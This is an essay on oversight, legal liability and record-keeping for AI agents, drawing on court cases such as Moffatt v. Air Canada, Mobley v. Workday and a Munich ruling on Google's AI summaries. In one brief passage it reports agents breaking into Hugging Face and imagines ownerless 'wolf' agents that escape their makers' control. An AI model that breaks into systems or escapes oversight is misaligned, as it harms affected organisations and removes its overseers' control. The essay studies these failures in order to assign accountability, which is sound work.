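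**Approving plans** instead of single steps gives people fewer and more interesting decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people engage more with plans, but not that they catch more errors, because a user may reject a sound plan out of preference. The agent may also depart from the plan, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. Plan approval therefore works best with a control layer that stops the agent from going beyond the plan.

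### Judgment before the agent runs

Approving a plan moves the human decision earlier. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, go further and argue that people should do much of their oversight before the agent starts. Checking every action removes the benefit of using an agent, while checking only the overall results may come too late.

In their scheme, the person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and which events should involve a person again. The agent works within these conditions. Afterwards, the person examines the pattern of its actions and revises the conditions. This resembles a mandate but gives more attention to the reasons behind the rules.

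The main example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but could have approved each refusal without noticing it. A condition that gives students priority would help, as would a weekly review of who got a meeting.

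The studies of reviewers strengthen the case for anticipatory oversight. One careful decision about the conditions, made with colleagues and without a queue, is likely to get more thought than the fiftieth request of the day. But a mistake in the conditions affects every case. The manufacturer's 250,000-euro threshold was a condition set in advance, and it let every cheaper contract through unchecked. Anticipatory oversight therefore depends on later inspection as much as on drafting the conditions. The argument for it is philosophical and still needs to be tested with the kind of experiment that exposed the weaknesses of ordinary review.

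The approach also changes who answers for errors. Baum and colleagues assign "strict moral answerability" to the person who set the conditions. That person must account for what the agent did, even without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions. They are accountable but not necessarily liable. This partly closes Matthias's responsibility gap, since somebody must answer even when nobody could have predicted the particular error, and makes it harder to turn the reviewer into a moral crumple zone.

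It could still put the blame on the wrong person. The head of the manufacturer's legal department could have defined "standard terms", but had no way to stop the application provider from removing a check. Baum and colleagues partly address this by separating failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. "Accept standard terms" was a failure of specification, and turning it into a price threshold was a failure of translation. An agent ignoring a clear limit would be a failure of compliance. It was a failure of inspection if nobody noticed that the warnings about liability caps had stopped.

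### Which approvals count

People use the word "approval" for two different acts. A finance director who approves a 300,000-euro purchase authorises the company to spend the money, and can answer for the spending without reading every clause of the contract. A lawyer who approves the contract vouches that its terms are acceptable, which is useful only if the lawyer had a realistic chance of finding a bad clause.

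Reviewers need information and authority before it is fair to blame them for errors. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, also call for procedures to escalate and correct problems. All of these are necessary, but they are not enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors. The physicians in Pakistan had trained for the task, had other sources to consult and could reject any recommendation, but bad advice still misled them. A company that relies on approval to catch errors should therefore know roughly how many its reviewers catch.

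A reviewer can answer for an approval when they check something specific against the original, as the lawyer would by finding the liability clause and typing in the cap. A manager can also answer for a plan they approve if they understand its limits and software enforces them.

Approving the fiftieth permission request in a coding session is mostly a formality. A recruiter's approval of one shortlist is likewise little proof that a ranking system is fair, because bias may show up only across hundreds of choices.

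Reviewing the manufacturer's sixty contracts a day was also a formality, but it need not be. Suppose the manufacturer adopts the better mandate, which sends a lawyer only the contracts without an acceptable liability cap. If there are twelve of these a day, the lawyer can spend 25 minutes on each and finish in five hours. The lawyer then answers for those twelve. The other 48 go out under the mandate, so the head of the legal department answers for them and should have someone read a few of them every week.

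## Who pays when harm occurs

A lawyer who carefully reads twelve contracts a day will still sometimes miss a bad clause, and somebody then has to bear the loss. Courts take a narrower approach to this than the five views do. A judge has to decide whether a particular defendant owes a particular claimant money, and nearly always does so using rules much older than AI.

Three of those rules matter most here, and the first is negligence. A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, takes less care than a reasonable company would, and causes harm as a result. The injured person has to prove all of this. Employers normally pay for their employees' carelessness at work, so an outsider harmed by a careless reviewer will usually sue the enterprise.

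Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm that a defective product causes. In the EU, the injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The third rule concerns acting through an agent. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. If a purchasing manager with the right authority signs a contract, the contract binds the company. Software isn't a legal person, so an AI agent can't be an agent in this sense. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The firm expects courts to ask whether the company or person that deployed the software authorised what it did.

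### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the airline's website ruled this out, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held that the airline had been negligent in giving wrong information, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

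Moffatt v. Air Canada supports the view that the enterprise is responsible, because the airline alone had to pay Moffatt. Air Canada could still have tried to recover the money from its supplier, but 650 dollars was probably too little to justify the legal fees.

### Workday and the rejected applicants

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

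American discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. The federal court in California found no support for the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it.

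A claimant normally argues agency to hold a principal liable for what its agent did, but Mobley argued it to hold the agent itself liable. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the theory, and that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. Without the theory, a supplier could screen people for thousands of employers and leave each one separately liable for the same fault.

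In 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim. Workday said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). That figure includes applicants of all ages, and a rejection is not evidence of discrimination. Still, it shows how much more a supplier has at stake than any one of its customers.

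Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but disadvantage older people more. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that position. In June, Judge Rita Lin again refused to dismiss most of Mobley's claims, according to GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026). Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that this was not a ruling on the merits. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

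### Google's AI summaries

Two related Munich publishers found that a Google search for their shop's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI summary that began with "Yes". The summary accused them of luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid detection. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning that concerned a different company and did not mention the publishers.

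On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims (LG München I, 2026). Each breach can cost Google up to 250,000 euros. The publishers sought an injunction, not damages, so Google owes them no compensation under this ruling, but it must pay 80% of the court costs.

German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for a linked page only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges treated Google's AI summary differently because it contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also have compared the summary with the sources, but did not, even after the publishers complained. The judges added that a narrower rule would leave victims with nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the false statements.

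Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read nothing else. The judges also pointed out that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

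Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes similar rulings or reasoning from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so a higher court will probably address the issue whether or not Google appeals.

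Schneier estimates Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of 10%. The estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would include many false statements about real people. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

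### Whom the cases reached

PYMNTS describes a fourth case, in which a federal court in March 2026 temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into people's Amazon accounts. The account holders had told the agent to log in, but Amazon had not agreed.

| Case | Party it reached | Parties it left out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Enterprise | Whoever supplied the chatbot or its model | Decided, but does not bind other courts |
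| *Mobley v. Workday* | Application provider | The employers that rejected Mobley | Pending |
| Munich publishers v. Google | One company in three roles: model provider, application provider and enterprise | The websites that Google summarised | Not final when reported in June |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Application provider | The users who gave the instructions | On appeal when reported in June |

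These cases give the first view little support. The courts considered whether the company being sued had done enough to be liable, and none looked for a single accountable party for each component. A ruling against one company does not release the others, so if Mobley wins, other applicants can still sue employers.

The second and third views fit the cases better. Moffatt's claim reached the enterprise, while Mobley's reached a supplier because of the task the supplier performed. The Munich judges relied on control, as the third view would, but did not have to divide it among several parties because Google supplied the model, built the product and offered it to the public.

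Nobody approved the output before it took effect in any of these cases, although for Mobley's rejections this is only his allegation. The cases are therefore weak evidence about the professional view and don't settle how a court would treat the manufacturer's lawyer. Courts have punished lawyers for unchecked AI output, but they did so because the lawyers broke duties owed to the court.

The Munich ruling would not simply carry over to the manufacturer either. The publishers never agreed to check Google's work and could not have stopped the summary from appearing. But the manufacturer employed a lawyer to check each contract, as its application provider would point out. The manufacturer could still borrow one argument from the Munich case, that a product sold to save time is not much use if the customer has to redo all its work.

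### "The AI did it"

Air Canada's main argument would now fail in California, where a state law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 covers most of the chain, from the model provider to the enterprise, but it does not make any company in it automatically liable. It prevents a defendant from blaming the software, but the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that another company was at fault. The law still helps an injured person when companies blame each other, because a company, unlike software, can pay damages.

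### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

Suppose a hospital uses an application built on a general-purpose model, and the application recommends that a nurse give a patient twice the correct dose. The patient can claim from the application provider without proving carelessness. If a defect in the model made the application defective, the patient can also claim from the model provider, because the model is a component of the product. Each company can owe the full amount, and whichever pays can seek a share from the other. The hospital is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it would depend on other rules, such as negligence.

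Several changes make these claims easier. Covington (2025) explains that manufacturers answer for defects that arise while a product is under their control, including those caused by a failure to provide updates. A court may presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and technical reasons make it excessively difficult to prove. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that faulty updates can trigger liability and that claimants no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage. DIHK's *Product liability extended* reports that liability caps are also being removed. Software that people develop and share outside commercial activity stays exempt, according to heise's *Update for liability law*.

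The manufacturer can't recover its 400,000 euros under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes.

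The directive would not have helped in the three leading cases either. Moffatt lost money, Mobley alleges discrimination, and the publishers complained of damage to their reputation. Office software typically causes these kinds of harm, so the directive will rarely apply to most governed workflows. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves other claims, such as those based on contract or fault, to national law, and the manufacturer would have to rely on one of those.

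The directive also partly addresses Matthias's gap, where a machine does harm that nobody could have foreseen. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may drop this defence, and Covington lists nine that are keeping it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out, as its existing law does, so a Finnish patient could get compensation for a defect that no expert could have found.

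#### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by a law firm, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other member states had published or prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement from the governing coalition. This brought the total to at least four of 27, and Slovakia and the Netherlands had also been well advanced in August. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

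In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. The courts there will apply the old law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

Products already on the market also stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

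#### The proposal that the Commission dropped

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. A rejected job applicant could have used this directive but cannot use the product liability rules. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

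Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the EU to revive its proposal for AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the calls for a liability act to recent incidents in which agents caused harm before their developers had released them.

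Kokalari's reply addresses preventing harm better than compensating people for it. The AI Act's fines go to public authorities, so an applicant who lost a job because of a biased ranking receives none of the money. The applicant can still sue under national law, but would have to prove fault without the supplier's records unless a national rule grants access to them.

### Following the 400,000 euros

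For now, the manufacturer's best claim is under its contract with the application provider, which in the earlier example limited damages to one year's fees, or 40,000 euros. Suppose a court assigns half the blame to the application provider for removing the check for liability caps and half to the manufacturer for its own mistakes.

Without a limit on damages, each company would bear 200,000 euros. The next table shows how the result changes with the contract terms.

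| Limit on damages | Application provider pays | Manufacturer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Provider excludes all liability for output | 0 | 400,000 |
| One year's fees | 40,000 | 360,000 |
| Three years' fees | 120,000 | 280,000 |
| Five years' fees | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| No limit | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Under the one-year limit, the application provider has half of the blame but pays a tenth of the loss. Raising the limit above five years' fees would not help the manufacturer, because its own share of the blame would then determine how much it recovers. The manufacturer would gain more from defining "standard terms" than from negotiating to raise the limit to six years' fees.

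The other parties in the chain hardly affect the result. The application provider might ask the model provider to contribute, since the model misread the clause. If the model provider promised nothing about accuracy and documented that its model makes such mistakes, it will probably pay nothing. Even if it agreed to pay a quarter of the 40,000 euros, the application provider would save only 10,000 euros and the manufacturer would still bear its 360,000. The supplier of the control layer probably owes nothing either, since its software applied the rule correctly. The lawyer is an employee, and few companies sue employees for ordinary mistakes.

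A court might not enforce the limit. German courts, for example, often refuse to enforce such limits when they appear in standard terms, even between two companies. If a court refused here, the manufacturer would recover another 160,000 euros, so the choice of governing law could matter more to it than any of the contract's terms on AI.

Application providers have a serious argument for these limits. One faulty update reaches all their customers at once. If 25 of this provider's 500 customers suffer the same loss, half of the total is 5 million euros, a quarter of its yearly revenue of 20 million. The one-year limit reduces the bill to 1 million. A small software firm without any limit could go bankrupt, and its customers would then recover very little.

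#### People outside the contract

The manufacturer must pay the full 400,000 euros to the company on the other side of the bad contract, whatever the manufacturer and its suppliers have agreed. That company has no contract with the application provider, and the manufacturer can't use its software's misreading of the clause as a reason not to pay.

The answer could be different if an agent had made the contract by itself and the other company had noticed that something was wrong. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which makes the user of a system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was not behaving as intended. This seems fair, because a supplier that sees an obvious mistake can ask about it before signing.

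Frankfurt Kurnit also notes that an agreement between a business and its vendor doesn't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be sceptical of a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled. If an employer owes a rejected applicant 50,000 euros, its contract with the software supplier determines only how much of that sum the employer can recover from the supplier.

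### What insurance covers

Insurance could spread these losses, but an ordinary general liability policy is unlikely to cover the manufacturer's 400,000 euros. Such policies pay mainly for injuries and property damage, and they usually exclude obligations that a company took on in a contract, as the manufacturer did here. The application provider is in a better position because professional liability insurance typically covers mistakes in a company's services. Its insurer might pay most of the 40,000 euros.

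Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Some insurers have written broader exclusions. A company that adopts an AI product mid-year may therefore find that its next policy no longer covers what the product does.

The new EU rules could open further gaps in insurance coverage. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, advises them to check existing business policies because the new law creates risks those policies may not cover. A software company that never thought of itself as a manufacturer may have no product liability insurance.

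Other insurers are willing to cover AI liability. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a system before covering it, and the policy can pay if the system later performs worse than expected. This cover would suit a fault like the missing check, which made a working product worse. It is less suited to a model that has always misread one clause in a hundred, because the insurer already expects those errors and will charge for them.

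If thousands of companies use the same model, one fault can produce thousands of claims in the same week. This is why insurers find AI risk hard to price and why application providers want limits on damages. Car accidents, by contrast, mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict next year's total quite well.

### Proposals for reform

#### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose sorting AI systems roughly as medieval English law sorted animals. Their two tests are how much risk a system poses and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

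| Category | Risk | Accountable owner | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | Low | Yes | New York City's business-advice chatbot | Owner corrects mistakes and compensates people |
| Dangerous dog | High | Yes | Software that ranks emergency patients | Closer regulation, and the owner can be liable |
| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have altered | Mostly tolerated, with liability for malice or extreme carelessness |
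| Wolf | High | No | Agents that earn money and create more agents | Existing law may reach nobody |

The scheme's main attraction is that nobody has to explain how the software reached its decision. New York's chatbot told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but the city had put the chatbot on its website, which is enough to identify the city as the owner.

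The analogy is less helpful when several companies share the work. A dog usually has one keeper, but the manufacturer's application involved a model provider, an application provider and an enterprise, each controlling something different. The scheme would make it easier to seek compensation from all of them, but it doesn't show how to divide the amount among them.

The risk category also depends on how the customer uses the product, so a supplier might not know which category applies to what it has sold.

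Medieval communities killed wolves, but that did not compensate farmers for their sheep. The wolf category also creates a bad incentive, because if a system counts as ownerless once its maker loses control, the maker could escape liability through its own carelessness. Farrar compares wolves with the OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but those agents had an obvious owner. The law would do better to treat a system that escapes its maker's control as an escaped dog and continue to hold whoever let it out liable.

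#### Making the deployer pay

Under Schneier's simpler rule, the law would treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. If a company would be liable for a human employee's false statement, it should be liable for the same statement from software. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing people with AI.

A rule based only on deployment works well for companies like Air Canada. It is harsher on people who use a shopping agent at home, since they have arguably deployed it too. Schneier raises this problem when he asks whether Visa, which is building such agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for purchases that customers didn't want. The rule could leave customers to pay for them, so consumers need a separate protection, like the limits many countries already place on cardholders' losses from fraud.

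#### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic proposal builds on Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, without being ordered to.

Limits on damages weaken this incentive. Suppose faulty updates cost five of the application provider's 500 customers 400,000 euros each in an average year, or 2 million in total. If damages are limited to one year's fees, the provider pays at most 200,000 of that. A testing programme that costs 300,000 euros and prevents all five losses would save the provider and its customers a combined 1.7 million, but it would leave the provider 100,000 worse off. If the provider had to bear the full 2 million, it would run the tests.

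One objection is that a judge may not be able to tell who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, because the cost of testing an update is in the provider's records and the cost of reading contracts more slowly is in the customer's. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would instead divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm, with the regulated company that uses the AI still bearing the main responsibility. Their approach is fairer when several parties are at fault, but it leaves even more to dispute in court.

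A second objection is that charging one party makes the others careless. If the application provider paid for every bad contract, the manufacturer would have little reason to spend an afternoon defining "standard terms". Courts can deal with this by reducing damages when the claimant was also at fault, as in the calculation above.

Some economists would add that companies can sort this out themselves. If the testing programme saves 1.7 million euros, customers should be willing to pay a little more for a product that includes it. But customers would need to know what the provider tests, and 500 separate customers can't easily negotiate together.

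A narrower reform would avoid most of these problems. Lawmakers could leave limits on damages in place for ordinary errors but remove them when a supplier knowingly weakens a safeguard and doesn't tell its customers. The provider's liability would still be limited for the model's unpredictable mistakes, which it can't fully prevent, and it could avoid unlimited liability for weakening a safeguard by emailing its customers about the change. In the manufacturer's case, the rule would raise the application provider's payment from 40,000 to 200,000 euros.

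## Whether a failure can be traced to one party

Splitting the 400,000 euros in half assumes the court knows that an update removed the check for liability caps. The manufacturer would have to prove this, perhaps two years later, against a company that has updated its product many times since.

An attempt to trace a failure to one party might not succeed because nobody kept the records, a problem that better logging would solve. Better logging would not help if the application provider has the records but owes the manufacturer no duty to hand them over. Nor would it help if the records are complete but show several causes, each enough to produce the failure on its own.

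### What a record must hold

Jenkins and colleagues drew on a three-day workshop with 30 experts in March 2026. They describe traceability as the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted. Reconstructing them for the manufacturer's contract takes six kinds of record.

| Record | What it would settle | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Whether the model changed shortly before it misread the clause | Model provider and application provider |
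| The application's instructions and checks | Whether the check for liability caps was running that day | Application provider |
| The mandate in force, and who last changed it | What "standard terms" meant, and who chose 250,000 euros | Manufacturer |
| Documents the application retrieved | Whether it compared the clause with the current list of preferred clauses | Application provider |
| Each action, with its time and result | Which checks ran, and when the contract went out | Application provider and supplier of the control layer |
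| Each approval, with what the screen showed | Whether the lawyer saw the clause, a summary or neither | Application provider |

The log has to list the checks that ran as well as their results, because "no problems found" looks the same whether the application checked the liability clause and found nothing wrong or never checked it.

The approval record should also include the summary on the screen. If the summary stated that liability was capped, the lawyer has a much better defence.

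An investigator may also want to run the contract through the old version of the model again. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one rerun proves little and a hundred are much better evidence. Rerunning is possible only while somebody still has the old version, and model providers eventually retire theirs.

Keeping all these records puts privacy at risk. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate details about patients, and that logging users' activity can itself become surveillance. They suggest limiting access by role, disclosing only what a reviewer needs, and keeping routine data and evidence for different lengths of time. At the manufacturer, a log of the minutes spent on each contract could prove that the lawyer had too much work, but a manager could also use it to pressure the slowest lawyer to work faster.

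### What software tools record

Software development is a good test of how much records can show, because its tools already store every change to a program. Farrag and Saber's August 2026 study also noted what record each of the nine events in a code change leaves. The table shows their results for GitHub's Copilot agent.

| Event | Human check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | Not applicable | The assignment |
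| Approving the plan | Possible but not required | The plan, visible in the session |
| Writing the change | Not applicable | A signed entry with the agent as author and the human as co-author |
| Asking to merge the change into the main program | Not applicable | The request |
| Running automated checks | Required by default before they start | Not applicable |
| Review | Advised | A comment, if the reviewer submits one |
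| Approval | Required if the customer turns this on | A log entry that somebody submitted a review |
| Merging | Required | The merge |
| Putting the program into use | Required if the customer turns this on | The approval |

None of the 18 policy documents in the study mentions any of the nine events in this sequence in its software sense, so the contracts don't tie the user's duty to check output to any particular step.

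Approval leaves the weakest record. According to GitHub's documentation, its audit log keeps a submitted review for 180 days and has no field showing whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it. Farrag and Saber conclude that, seven months later, nobody could establish from these records who endorsed a change and why. Their conclusion is based on what the vendors have published, and a company's own systems may keep more.

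Records from different tools can also conflict. GitHub lists the agent as the author of its changes, but Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the human's account, with a label in the text. According to Cursor's documentation, a change that Cursor treats as merged may appear in GitHub as closed without merging.

Farrag and Saber cite a separate study of real projects, in which researchers inspected 717 agent-written changes by hand. The researchers found no visible interaction with a reviewer in 5.5% of the accepted changes, and no visible reason for the decision in 33.1% of the rejected ones. Somebody may have read these changes carefully without writing anything down, but nobody could prove it later.

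A legal department needs to keep approvals for much longer than 180 days, because an uncapped liability clause may not cause harm until years after signing. It should keep them for at least as long as someone could still bring a claim under the contract.

### Records that another company holds

Even a perfect log is of little use to the manufacturer if only the application provider can read it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the person supervising an agent may see only the final output, even though the mistake happened in an earlier step whose log belongs to another company.

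The EU has tried to make suppliers more forthcoming. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that parliamentary officials wanted to extend duties to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final amendment extended the rule on written agreements to models, but only for high-risk systems, so it does not help the manufacturer.

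The manufacturer can instead ask for a contract that gives it the records. A right to daily copies is better than a right to request them after a failure, when the provider has a reason to delay and may already have deleted the data. A court can sometimes order a company to disclose records, but only if they still exist. The manufacturer can also create its own evidence. A weekly test on old contracts would show roughly when the warnings stopped, even if the provider disclosed nothing.

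### Four hospital systems and one harmless update

Sometimes it is hard to find anyone who did something wrong. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different companies for its surgical patients.

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications within 30 days.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
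- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses tighter limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to spare the staff false alarms.
- System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

Each system has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone. The supplier of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The supplier declared this kind of change in advance, so the AI Act probably doesn't treat it as a substantial modification.

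But System C's limits depend on the old scores. Suppose C treats anyone with a risk below 10% as low-risk, and the update lowers one patient's score from 12% to 8%, which may even be more accurate. C now raises the alarm only after a larger fall in blood pressure, and the nurses arrive too late.

An investigator with good logs can establish how this happened. They could run the patient's data through the old version of A, give the resulting score to C, and see whether the alarm would have come earlier. The hospital would need help from both suppliers to do this.

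The investigator would still find no obvious breach. A's supplier improved its product as planned, C worked as designed, and the hospital used both according to their instructions. Schnurr finds it unclear where the modification took place or how to divide responsibility between the suppliers and whoever connected their systems. The Act also gives little guidance on how companies should tell each other about changes.

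Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. That would catch a product that changes gradually after its original assessment, but it would not help here, where a single update to one product disrupted another.

It is easier to say who could have prevented the harm. A's supplier may not know that C exists. C's supplier designed its product to use an outside risk rating, so it could have added a warning for sudden shifts in the ratings, such as a drop in the share of high-risk patients from 30% to 20%. Only the hospital is certain to know how all four systems connect, so it should test the whole chain after every update, and its contracts should require each supplier to announce updates beforehand. The Act also gives C's supplier some reason to act, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor,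 where relevant, how their products interact with other AI systems.

### Calculating each party's share

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) goes further and proposes calculating how much responsibility each party bears. It argues that agent systems should carry "provenance", a structured record of how each outcome came about. People should be able to use this record to measure each party's contribution, trace it through the system and intervene before the harm is complete. Each party would also document its obligations before the system goes into use.

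They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's relevant decisions had been neutralised).

Suppose the check that the application provider removed had searched each contract for a liability figure. The manufacturer reruns its 90,000-euro contract 100 times through the old version, which gives a warning 90 times. If a lawyer would have acted on every warning, the chance of loss with the check in place was 10%. The loss happened without the check, so κ for the application provider is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Suppose tests with planted errors show that lawyers given 25 minutes per contract find 60% of such clauses. Then κ for the manufacturer, which set the workload, is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

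A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed company in its position should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by avoiding tests. Both companies should have foreseen this loss, so they share responsibility in the ratio 0.9 to 0.6, which is 60% for the application provider and 40% for the manufacturer.

The parties' shares need not add up to 100%. Hu and colleagues assign the remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification, but failed to. Shares of 30% and 20%, with 50% for institutions, have the same ratio as 60% and 40% and satisfy all of their conditions equally well. The formula doesn't determine the institutions' share, so somebody still has to decide it.

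The result also depends on which decisions one neutralises. The 0.6 assumes that the manufacturer changed only the workload. If it had also defined "standard terms" and sent risky contracts to a senior lawyer, the chance of catching the clause might have been 90%, which would make the split 50–50. The lawyer's κ is even less certain. It is 1 if the contract could not go out without the lawyer's approval, because removing the approval then prevents the loss, and 0 if the contract would have gone out anyway.

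Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe κ directly and present it as a guide to the evidence people should collect. Their experiments test the more modest claim that software trained on AI agents' logs can predict, while an agent is still working, whether the agent is about to fail. On four sets of tasks, the software did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. In one set, it learned to treat a badly chosen web search early in a task as a warning sign, with a risk score of 0.51.

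A warning like this could help somebody stop an agent in time, but it is weak evidence about who is to blame. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad searches to the developer of the agent's search tool, for not setting proper limits. That is their interpretation, and they did not rerun the tasks with a better tool to see whether the failures went away.

### When several causes are each sufficient

The formula works less well when either of two failures would have been enough on its own to cause the problem. Suppose instead that the removed check relied on the model's reading of each clause. Because the model misread this clause, it would have missed the problem even if the application provider had kept the check. A correct reading would not have helped either, because the check that would have used it was gone.

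Correcting both failures would have produced the warning, but correcting either one alone would not, so κ is zero for both the model provider and the application provider. Under Hu and colleagues' definitions, responsibility for the missing warning would pass to institutions, although both companies clearly contributed to it.

A method from game theory, the Shapley value, avoids this result. It averages what each correction adds when the failures are corrected one at a time, in every possible order. If correcting both prevents the loss 90% of the time, the first correction adds nothing and the second adds 0.9, in either order. Each company therefore gets 0.45. American courts reach a similar result when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Someone who carelessly started one of the fires can't escape liability by pointing to the other.

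But the application provider chose to remove the check, whereas every language model sometimes misreads a clause, and an equal split ignores that difference. Courts, or the parties in their contracts, have to decide how much it should count, because more detailed logs can't settle that question.

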